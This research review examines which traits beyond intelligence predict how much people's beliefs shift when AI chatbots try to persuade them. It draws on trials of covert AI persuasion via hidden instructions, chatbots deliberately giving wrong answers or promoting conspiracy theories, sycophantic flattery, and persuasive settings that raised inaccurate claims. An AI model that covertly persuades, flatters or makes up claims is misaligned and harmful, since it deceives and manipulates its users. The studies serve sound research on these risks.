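# Cognitive traits beyond intelligence that predict susceptibility to persuasion by AI

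## What it means to be susceptible to persuasion by AI

Susceptibility to persuasion by AI is how much a person's beliefs or behaviour change because an AI system tried to change them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as communication meant to change what others believe, feel or intend to do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now do this in conversation, answering each objection as it comes up.

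Psychologists have long measured traits that predict who believes false claims, and several of these traits are partly separate from intelligence. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the term dysrationalia for poor reasoning in intelligent people. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking (need for cognition), how readily they recognise that their beliefs may be wrong (intellectual humility) and how much meaning they find in impressive-sounding nonsense (bullshit receptivity). They differ too in schizotypy, a range of traits, such as odd beliefs and suspiciousness, that resemble mild features of schizophrenia. Traits that predict belief in false claims may or may not predict who will believe a misleading chatbot.

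### Believing, being moved and being harmed

A person's current beliefs come from years of upbringing, reading and company, so researchers can't tell from them alone how easily that person is persuaded. People with many false beliefs can be harder to persuade than people with accurate ones. A questionnaire about conspiracy theories measures existing beliefs, but to measure susceptibility, researchers have to present people with a message and see whether their beliefs change.

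Whether a change in belief is harmful depends on whether the new belief is false and on what the person then does about it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 33rd percentile. Being easy to persuade was an advantage in those trials.

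Acting on a message is also distinct from being convinced by it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged 14,779 British adults to support and sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that most improved people's opinion of a petition did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across 15 experimental conditions was only 0.05. In exploratory analyses, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. A single "persuadability" score would hide this difference, because the people who are easiest to convince may not be the easiest to mobilise.

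### Predictors and moderators

Nobody can observe one person's susceptibility directly, because the same person cannot both have and not have the conversation. Comparing answers before and after does not solve this problem, because answers can change for other reasons. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, describes a Canadian election experiment in which supporters of Mark Carney who had put their chance of voting at 100% rated it 1.2 points lower after talking to a pro-Carney chatbot. The chatbot may not have caused the drop, since people at the top of a scale can only move down, and some will do so when asked again, whatever happens in between.

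Researchers therefore assign people at random to a persuasive conversation or to a comparison group, and then ask whether the gap between the groups varies with a trait. A trait that makes the gap larger or smaller is a moderator. The usual model is a regression:

later belief = b0 + b1(treatment) + b2(trait) + b3(treatment × trait) + b4(earlier belief)

Treatment is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for everyone else. If the trait score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, b0 is the baseline, b1 is the effect of the conversation on a person with an average score, and b4 adjusts for each person's initial belief. The coefficient b2 is the remaining link between the trait and later belief among people who did not have the conversation. The conversation changes a person's belief by b1 + b3(trait), so only b3 shows whether the trait changes susceptibility.

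If the chatbot raises belief in a false claim by 10 points on average and b3 is 5, a person one standard deviation above average on the trait moves 15 points, and a person one standard deviation below moves 5. If b3 is zero, both move 10 points, even if the high scorers started 20 points higher on the belief scale. In that case, the trait predicts false belief well but doesn't predict susceptibility.

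Interaction terms in published tables need careful reading. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, a pro-Trump chatbot left Trump supporters 2.2 points more likely to vote than a pro-Harris chatbot did. The interaction with initial likelihood of voting was −2.6, so the effect disappeared for supporters who began one standard deviation above average. This is probably because the median supporter had already answered 100% and could not go higher. A ceiling like this can by itself make a variable look like a moderator. Also, only the treatment is randomly assigned, so if people high in some trait change their views more, the cause may be their age or education.

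With equal groups and a standardised trait, a trial estimates the interaction (b3) about as precisely as the main effect (b1), but b3 is usually much smaller. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect with the same confidence takes roughly four times as many people. Findings on trust in AI, a person's general expectation that AI output is dependable, illustrate this difficulty. Trust was the most important predictor of larger effects in an after-the-fact analysis of the Canadian data, but age was the most important in the Polish data. In the American field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot moved 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not moved 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

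### How persuasive AI is on average

As recently as 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Those studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several tested a single written message rather than a conversation.

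Later trials have superseded that result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, listeners rated a British policy on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether it was human, and rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

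| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners | Further points AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared.

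In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

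Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether 14 characteristics of the listeners moderated the AI's advantage over human persuaders. Only the listener's starting attitude and knowledge of the issue remained significant moderators after correction for multiple testing. This advantage is different from susceptibility to the AI, because a trait that made people more susceptible to AI and human persuaders by the same amount would not change it.

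All of these listeners had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez and colleagues tried to find out what happens when people have not. They had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

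Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

Part of the explanation is that four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to bring it up. But this can't be the full explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068. Passing mentions have little effect, and the sentences naming the policy totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. When the researchers instead paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly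 instructed to favour it, attitudes moved by 0.168.

In ordinary life, a trait could affect persuasion by AI in two ways. It might make people change their minds more easily when an AI argues with them, or it might lead them to have more such conversations. Experiments that put everyone in a conversation can detect only the first effect.

### What personalised messages add

Personalising a chatbot's arguments made them slightly more persuasive in the largest test so far, despite the common fear that a chatbot will study its user and find the argument that works on that person alone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Giving the model information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added 0.43 percentage points to an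 effect of 8.5 points. No method of personalising added more than one point.

Smaller studies roughly fit that picture. In the Polish election experiment of Lin and colleagues, removing personalisation reduced the chatbot's 9.9-point effect by 1.6 points, which could be chance, while forbidding it to use facts reduced the effect by 7.7 points. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed, though personalisation affected how people took advice and what they disclosed.

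Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ only a little in how they respond to messages. This holds for differences in which message suits whom, since tailoring works by exploiting those differences. The result is much weaker evidence on whether some people move further than others whatever the message. If one listener shifts twice as far as another in response to every argument, the first is twice as susceptible, but tailoring gains nothing from that difference. The models also tailored their messages to opinions and demographic details, not to traits like intellectual humility or schizotypy.

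### Accuracy, discernment and bias

In the same experiments, the settings that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 30% of the models' claims inaccurate under the most persuasive combinations of settings, compared with 16% on average. The false claims themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling one model to fabricate information made it no more convincing. The models persuaded people by making many claims, and they were wrong more often when they made more of them.

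Listeners mostly failed to notice when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. In the trials with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and it differs from a general readiness to believe or to doubt. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators, separates the two. Imagine that every claim gives a person some feeling of plausibility, that true claims give a stronger feeling on average, and that the person accepts any claim above a personal threshold. The distance between the average true claim and the average false one, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime), which measures discernment. The position of the threshold is c, the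 response bias. A negative c marks a person inclined to accept, and a positive c a person inclined to reject. With z standing for the conversion of a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

c = −½ [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

A person who accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones has z values of 0.84 and 0.25, so d′ is about 0.59 and c is about −0.55. Another person, who accepts 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones, has z values of −0.25 and −0.84, which give the same d′ but a c of about +0.55.

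These two people are equally able to tell true claims from false ones, but a study that showed them only false claims would make one look three times as gullible as the other. The doubter rejects more of a chatbot's errors but also more of its corrections. A warning to distrust chatbots can therefore lower belief in false claims without improving anyone's judgement, and a trait associated with fewer false beliefs may reflect only a tendency to reject claims in general.

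### Sycophancy

In every experiment on opinions described so far, the chatbot argued for a position, and researchers could measure how far the listener moved toward it. A sycophantic chatbot instead endorses the user's own position. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the situation warrant.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to quit his job and live off an untested invention. A chatbot that argues would give him reasons for or against the plan, while a sycophantic one would praise his courage. The praise leaves his opinion unchanged, so a study that only measured whether people moved toward a fixed stance would find no effect, although he may now be more confident and less likely to ask anyone else. To detect this, a study has to track confidence and later behavior, and compare the flattering chatbot with one that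 answers candidly. Sycophancy can do harm without changing anyone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to behave considerately in personal conflicts.

The traits that predict susceptibility may differ too. Stubbornness protects people against argument, because being persuaded by an argument means conceding something. It doesn't obviously protect them against agreement, which stubborn people may especially welcome. In the regression above, the same trait could have a negative b3 when the treatment is a counter-argument and a positive b3 when it is flattery.

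## Dysrationalia: irrational thinking in intelligent people

Dysrationalia is a failure to think or act rationally despite adequate intelligence. In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) presented it as a new learning disability. Definitions of learning disability relied on a gap between IQ and attainment, as when a bright child reads poorly, and Stanovich argued that there can be a similar gap between IQ and rationality. He later wrote in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* that he modelled the word on "dyslexia" to draw attention to mental abilities that intelligence tests leave out. If he is right, a high IQ is weak protection against a misleading chatbot, and a test of rationality could identify at-risk people whom an intelligence test would miss.

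### Stanovich's argument

Cognitive scientists distinguish two kinds of rationality. Instrumental rationality means acting in the way that best serves one's goals, and epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Stanovich and West (2014) argue in *What intelligence tests miss* that intelligence tests measure neither directly. People taking such a test know that every question is a problem that needs effort, so their scores measure how well they reason once they have started.

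In everyday life, people reading a plausible paragraph have to notice for themselves that it needs checking, so rationality also takes a disposition to stop and think. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) quotes the psychologist Jonathan Evans on the difference between what people "are able to do and what they are inclined to do".

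Rationality also takes knowledge. Somebody who never learned how probabilities combine can think hard about a medical test result and still misread it. Stanovich calls this knowledge mindware, a word he borrowed from the cognitive scientist David Perkins. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* explains it as the rules, procedures and strategies that people use to think rationally. People can lack mindware or have "contaminated" mindware, Stanovich's term for learned ideas, such as superstitions, that make thinking worse.

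So far the argument concerns only what the tests contain. It would hold even if the most intelligent people were always the most rational, because a test can predict an ability without measuring it. Stanovich and West acknowledge this, so their case also depends on the empirical premise that people of equal intelligence differ considerably in their disposition to think and in their mindware.

Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011) distinguishes the "algorithmic mind" from the "reflective mind". The algorithmic mind is the capacity to imagine a situation without confusing it with what one actually believes, and to work through its consequences, for example by asking what else would be true if a rumour were false. The reflective mind is the tendency to notice that an automatic response may be wrong and to start that reasoning. In this scheme, intelligence tests measure the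 algorithmic mind, so an intelligent person with a weak reflective mind could work out that a chatbot's claim is false but doesn't try to.

### A cognitive reflection problem

The best-known measure of this tendency is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its most famous problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

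For most people the answer 10 cents springs to mind. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. Almost any university student can do this algebra, yet Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents.

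Another of Stanovich and West's examples shows why checking is not always enough. A virus infects one person in 1,000. A test for it detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus, the most common answer is 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and only one of them has the virus. People who don't know to take into account how common the virus is may check their answer several times and still say 95%.

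People can answer the bat-and-ball problem correctly without stopping to reflect. Burgoyne and colleagues describe an experiment by Thompson and others in which people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the right answer to reasoning problems as their first intuition, so they had no wrong intuition to correct. A high score on a cognitive reflection test may therefore mean that a person tends to check their intuitions, or that their intuitions about numbers are good.

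### Measuring rationality, and how much of it is intelligence

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a test of rationality, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Stanovich describes its 20 subtests in Visser (2016), *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*. Sixteen measure performance on problems, and four are questionnaires about contaminated mindware, including belief in conspiracy theories. Four further scales measure thinking dispositions but do not count towards the total score.

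The conspiracy questionnaire complicates research on false beliefs. If the total score includes belief in conspiracy theories, it will automatically correlate with such belief. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the four questionnaires, and Stanovich says the remaining 16 subtests capture virtually all of the variation in the full test.

In an interview with Hale (2016), *Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich reported how closely the subtests correlate with intelligence:

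| Skill | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, cognitive reflection, financial literacy | about 0.50 or higher |
| Avoiding overconfidence | 0.38 |
| Judging arguments without myside bias | 0.38 |
| Rejecting conspiracy theories | 0.34 |
| Choosing consistently when the same options are worded differently | 0.28 |
| Working out expected values | 0.21 |
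| Waiting for a larger reward | 0.06 |

Most of these figures are modest, and Stanovich takes them as evidence that rationality and intelligence can diverge. In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, the psychologist Ritchie (2017) looked instead at the total score, which correlates at 0.695 with a combination of three verbal tests, so the two scores share 48% of their variance. In Ritchie's view, the book's data refute its claim that intelligence tests ignore rationality.

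Both sets of figures are right, because adding up many subtests cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. Stanovich told Visser that the CART has a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.86. With 20 subtests, this implies an average correlation among them of about 0.23. If each subtest correlates at 0.36 with intelligence, and all count equally, the correlation of their total with intelligence is:

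20 × 0.36 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.23) ≈ 0.69

Modest correlations between intelligence and single skills therefore almost inevitably produce a strong correlation between intelligence and the total score. Researchers who use the total score to study susceptibility to AI will largely be measuring intelligence, much more so than if they used a single subtest, such as overconfidence.

Dysrationalia can still occur when intelligence and CART scores correlate at 0.695. If both scores follow a normal curve, about one in six people who are one standard deviation above average in intelligence will score below average on the CART, compared with half if the scores were unrelated. Some of the one in six will score below average only because of measurement error, and Ritchie expects that a fuller intelligence test and a correction for error would shrink the group further.

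Burgoyne and colleagues did make such a correction, in a sample of 331 people, and found a weaker link. Their latent-variable analysis estimated what several tests have in common, so that errors in any one test mattered less. Rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, which would put about one in four of those intelligent people below average in rationality. But they used only four rationality tests, all reasoning problems, and not all measured the same underlying ability. The CART also covers knowledge such as financial literacy, which may bring it closer to a verbal intelligence test. Timothy Bates reached a harsher conclusion from a study of twins. According to Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, the results suggest that irrationality might simply be another measure of low intelligence.

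Ritchie's more serious complaint is that the book does not try to show that the new test predicts anything an intelligence test does not (incremental validity). Without such evidence, he warns, psychologists risk the "jangle fallacy" of assuming that two measures differ because they have different names.

Stanovich had told Visser the year before that incremental validity was never the aim. Cognitive scientists have independent reasons for counting the skills in the CART as parts of rationality, whatever those skills correlate with. He compared rationality to driving. If braking, cornering and knowledge of the road rules all affect how many accidents a driver has, then they are all parts of driving skill, whether or not people who brake well also tend to corner well.

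This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it doesn't help predict whom a chatbot will mislead. For that purpose, a rationality test is worth giving only if it adds information that an intelligence test doesn't provide. Some evidence suggests that such tests can. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin and others in which people who did badly on a similar set of decision-making tests had more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

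### Myside bias

The best evidence for Stanovich's empirical premise comes from research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews experiments in which myside bias showed very little relation to intelligence.

In one study, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it. The researchers also examined 15 opinions that were influenced by people's own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept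 that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was not smaller among students of higher ability for any of the 15 opinions.

Intelligence does help when people are told to set their beliefs aside. In one kind of logic problem, students must assume that everything people smoke is good for their health and decide whether it follows that cigarettes are. It does, and students of higher ability are better at seeing this because the instructions warn them to ignore what they know about smoking. A chatbot gives no such warning when it argues for something its user wants to believe.

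The CART's correlation for myside bias, 0.38, shows that the relation with intelligence isn't always so weak. Earlier studies may have found weaker correlations because most of them tested university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general public, and a narrow range lowers correlations. But several of those studies found a correlation of zero, which a narrow range alone would not usually produce.

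A closely related trait is actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire, which is quick to add to a trial, but people may describe themselves as more open-minded than they are.

### False news and the dispute over motivated reasoning

People may believe false news because they do not stop to think, or because they reason to protect what they already want to believe. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested these explanations in *Lazy, not biased* (2019). In two studies, 3,446 online workers took the Cognitive Reflection Test and rated the accuracy of real and fake headlines. High scorers were better at telling the two apart, even when a headline suited their own politics. This fits the idea that people often believe fake news because they fail to reflect. It is weaker evidence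 that the disposition to reflect matters separately from cognitive capacity, because cognitive reflection is one of the parts of the CART most closely related to intelligence.

*Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) later pooled individual answers from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements of whether a news item was true. People with stronger analytic thinking skills were better at telling true news from false (a higher d′ in signal detection theory), but they were also more inclined to call any news false (a higher c). Some of their resistance to false news therefore came from a general tendency to doubt news. As the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled* reports, highly educated people were just as likely to fall for misinformation as people with less schooling.

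The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues instead that people have good reason to defend their group's beliefs, and that those who reason well will defend them more skilfully. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, for example, but that person can lose friends by disagreeing with their group. This account also challenges the notion of dysrationalia, because someone who keeps a belief that doesn't fit the evidence to avoid losing friends is being instrumentally rational.

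In a 2017 paper, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues tested the idea on 1,111 Americans. Some of them saw the results of a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. This is easy to miss because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice it. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. There, people who were good with numbers found the right answer mainly when it suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

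Later work has mostly failed to support the claim that skill makes political bias worse. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) pointed out that people's politics and their prior beliefs about the facts usually go together. In three studies that separated the two, political identity biased people's reasoning, but no more among sophisticated reasoners than among others. Sophistication did increase the influence of people's prior beliefs. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. Rand co-wrote both papers and the fake-news study, so they are not independent tests of his position.

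The meta-analysis partly supports Kahan. According to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's list of its key points, people with stronger analytic thinking also tended to show a stronger partisan bias. This is compatible with their better discernment, since someone can be good at spotting false headlines overall and still be more willing to believe headlines from their own side. This bias isn't necessarily irrational, because people with good reasons for their beliefs should find claims that fit those beliefs more plausible.

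### Rationality and persuasion by AI

All of this evidence is about which claims people believe, so it does not show whose beliefs a chatbot would change. No published trial appears to have tested whether, among people of equal intelligence, a rationality measure predicts how much an AI changes their beliefs.

Some large trials have come close to testing whether rationality predicts susceptibility to AI persuasion. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or, in a comparison group, discussed something unrelated. The researchers tested education, politics, religiosity and other characteristics as moderators, but only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently mattered. *The Political Ideology of Large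 Language Models* (2025) examined six moderators of AI persuasion on political topics, including political interest and how widely people follow the news. None of the six measured rationality, and trust in AI made no difference in this study.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments most relevant to this danger. In them, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Across all four, more educated people were only slightly harder to move. One standard deviation of education narrowed the gap between the two conversations' effects by 1.6 points. That gap was 39.1 points for the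 quarter of people who were easiest to move and 17.5 for the quarter who were hardest to move. People evidently differ a good deal in how easily they are moved, but the article's analysis does not include cognitive reflection, open-mindedness or any other measure of rationality as a moderator.

One experiment measured a trait from this family, actively open-minded thinking. In *Just the facts*, GPT-4 tried to talk 1,297 people out of conspiracy beliefs, across eight versions of the conversation. Participants who scored higher on the trait changed their beliefs more. Their greater susceptibility benefited them, since the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories.

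It is unknown whether open-minded people would also change their minds more for an AI that misleads them. They may respond to good evidence, in which case bad evidence should move them less, or they may respond to anything that looks like evidence. The second possibility is a concern because the only version of the conversation that failed was one in which the AI offered no counterevidence, and Costello and colleagues found that invented evidence can persuade about as well as real evidence. A Canadian thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, measured a different trait, decision-making style, and found that it did not affect how persuasive a chatbot was.

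Stanovich's theory makes a prediction that a trial could test with the regression from the previous section and two extra terms:

later belief = b0 + b1(treatment) + b2(rationality) + b3(treatment × rationality) + b4(earlier belief) + b5(intelligence) + b6(treatment × intelligence)

The theory implies that b3 will be negative when the chatbot argues for a false claim: among equally intelligent people, the more rational will change their beliefs less. When the chatbot argues for a true claim, b3 should be zero or positive. If b3 is negative in both cases, that would mean only that people who score high on rationality are harder to persuade in general.

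Such a trial would have to be large. With a correlation of 0.695 between rationality and intelligence, it would need nearly twice as many people to estimate b3 as precisely as if the traits were unrelated, because the correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 / (1 − 0.695²), or about 1.9. It would also need a good intelligence test, because a poor one would leave some differences in intelligence uncontrolled, and their effects would be wrongly attributed to rationality.

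The full CART is too long for most online experiments. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017) gives the full test's correlation as 0.97 with its short form and 0.88 with a much shorter version that has only probabilistic and scientific reasoning. That version would be a poor choice here because those two subtests are among the most closely related to intelligence.

Cognitive reflection may protect people less against chatbots than it does in the laboratory. The bat-and-ball problem contains everything needed to solve it, so anyone who stops to check can find the mistake. When a chatbot invents a government report, nothing in the conversation contradicts it, so even a user who stops to think has to look the report up. Checking facts does not always help either. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, only 5.9% of its claims in favour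 of the conspiracy theories were clearly false, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. To resist that kind of argument, people need the mindware to ask what else could explain the facts and what the AI has left out.

Kahan's account predicts instead that skilled reasoners should find more reasons to accept a chatbot's claims when they suit their politics, and more reasons to reject them when they don't, whether or not the claims are true. A trial that varied both the truth of the claim and the side it favoured could test the two theories against each other.

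## Need for cognition: whether people who enjoy thinking resist AI better

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, whereas tests of cognitive reflection show whether people check their first answer. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a scale for need for cognition in 1982. Three studies from 2026 conflict on whether people high in the trait resist AI better. In two of them, AI had less influence on these people, as one might expect if those who like picking arguments apart find more of the flaws in a misleading chatbot's case. In the third, people high in the trait said that AI had changed their opinions more.

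On the need for cognition scale, people rate how much they agree with each of a series of statements. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) used a six-statement version in Italian. People high in the trait agree with "I prefer complex problems over simple ones" and "I really like tasks that require devising new solutions to problems". They disagree with "Thinking is not my idea of fun", so researchers reverse the scores for that statement before combining them with the rest.

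These statements measure what people like, not how well they think. Someone can love arguing about economics and be bad at it, while a gifted accountant may avoid hard problems outside work.

### Why enjoying thought could help or hurt

Need for cognition is part of Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. When people have the motivation and the ability to do that, whether they change their minds depends on the quality of the arguments. When they lack either, they rely on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert.

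Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that chatbots offer plenty both to people who enjoy thinking and to people who don't. Chatbots give the first group reasons and counterarguments to examine. They also write fluently, confidently and fast, which the second group may take as signs of competence.

The theory makes two predictions about people who enjoy thinking. They should resist weak arguments better than other people do, and they should yield more to strong ones. Suppose a strong argument moves a careful reader by 20 points and a weak one moves that reader by nothing. A reader who relies on cues moves 10 points either way. If people high in the trait read carefully 80% of the time and people low in it 20% of the time, the average changes are:

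| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Low need for cognition | 12 | 8 | 10 |

In the regression from the first section, b3 would be large and positive for strong arguments, and large and negative for weak ones. A researcher who mixed the two kinds of argument and looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that need for cognition makes no difference to susceptibility.

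In this theory, a strong argument is one that people find convincing when they think about it, even if it is false. An invented statistic is a weak argument to someone who knows the field but may be a strong one to everybody else. So under this theory, people who enjoy thinking could be more susceptible to a chatbot's lies than people who barely listen, if the lies are convincing enough.

### An assistant that is wrong half the time

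The largest of the three studies tested whether people copy wrong answers from AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven reflection problems similar to the bat-and-ball problem, reworded so that fewer people would recognise them. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

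In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they still gave its answer 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the available advice was wrong.

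Shaw and Nave call this uncritical copying "cognitive surrender". After the problems, participants filled in a five-item need for cognition scale and a short questionnaire on trust in AI, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. In the first experiment, all correlations between the trait measures were between -0.19 and 0.19, so the need for cognition scale was not just measuring intelligence. However, very short tests are unreliable, which lowers correlations.

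The results are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each trait. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 0.65 for consulting the chatbot means that someone who would otherwise consult it half the time (odds of 1) does so 39% of the time (odds of 0.65).

| Outcome | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence | Trust in AI |
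|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the chatbot (first experiment) | 0.65 | 0.70 (could be chance) | 1.64 |
| Following it once consulted (first experiment) | 0.74 (could be chance) | 0.23 | 3.47 |
| Gap between accurate and faulty advice (all data) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 2.81 |
| Surrendering rather than correctly overriding (all data) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 4.36 |

The third row is the best overall measure of how much people's accuracy depended on the chatbot's. Across all the experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. A one-standard-deviation increase in need for cognition would reduce that to about 13 times, and the same increase in fluid intelligence would reduce it to about 11. The same increase in trust would raise it to about 45. The effect of need for cognition is the smallest of the three and the least certain (p = 0.032).

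In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition opened the chatbot less often, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting what it told them. The estimate of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51) is compatible with both strong protection and some harm. Fluid intelligence, by contrast, had a large effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice and an uncertain effect on whether they consulted it.

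Avoiding a chatbot is useful only if the chatbot is bad. If it is right a proportion q of the time, the first experiment's figures imply that people with access to it will solve this percentage of the problems:

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

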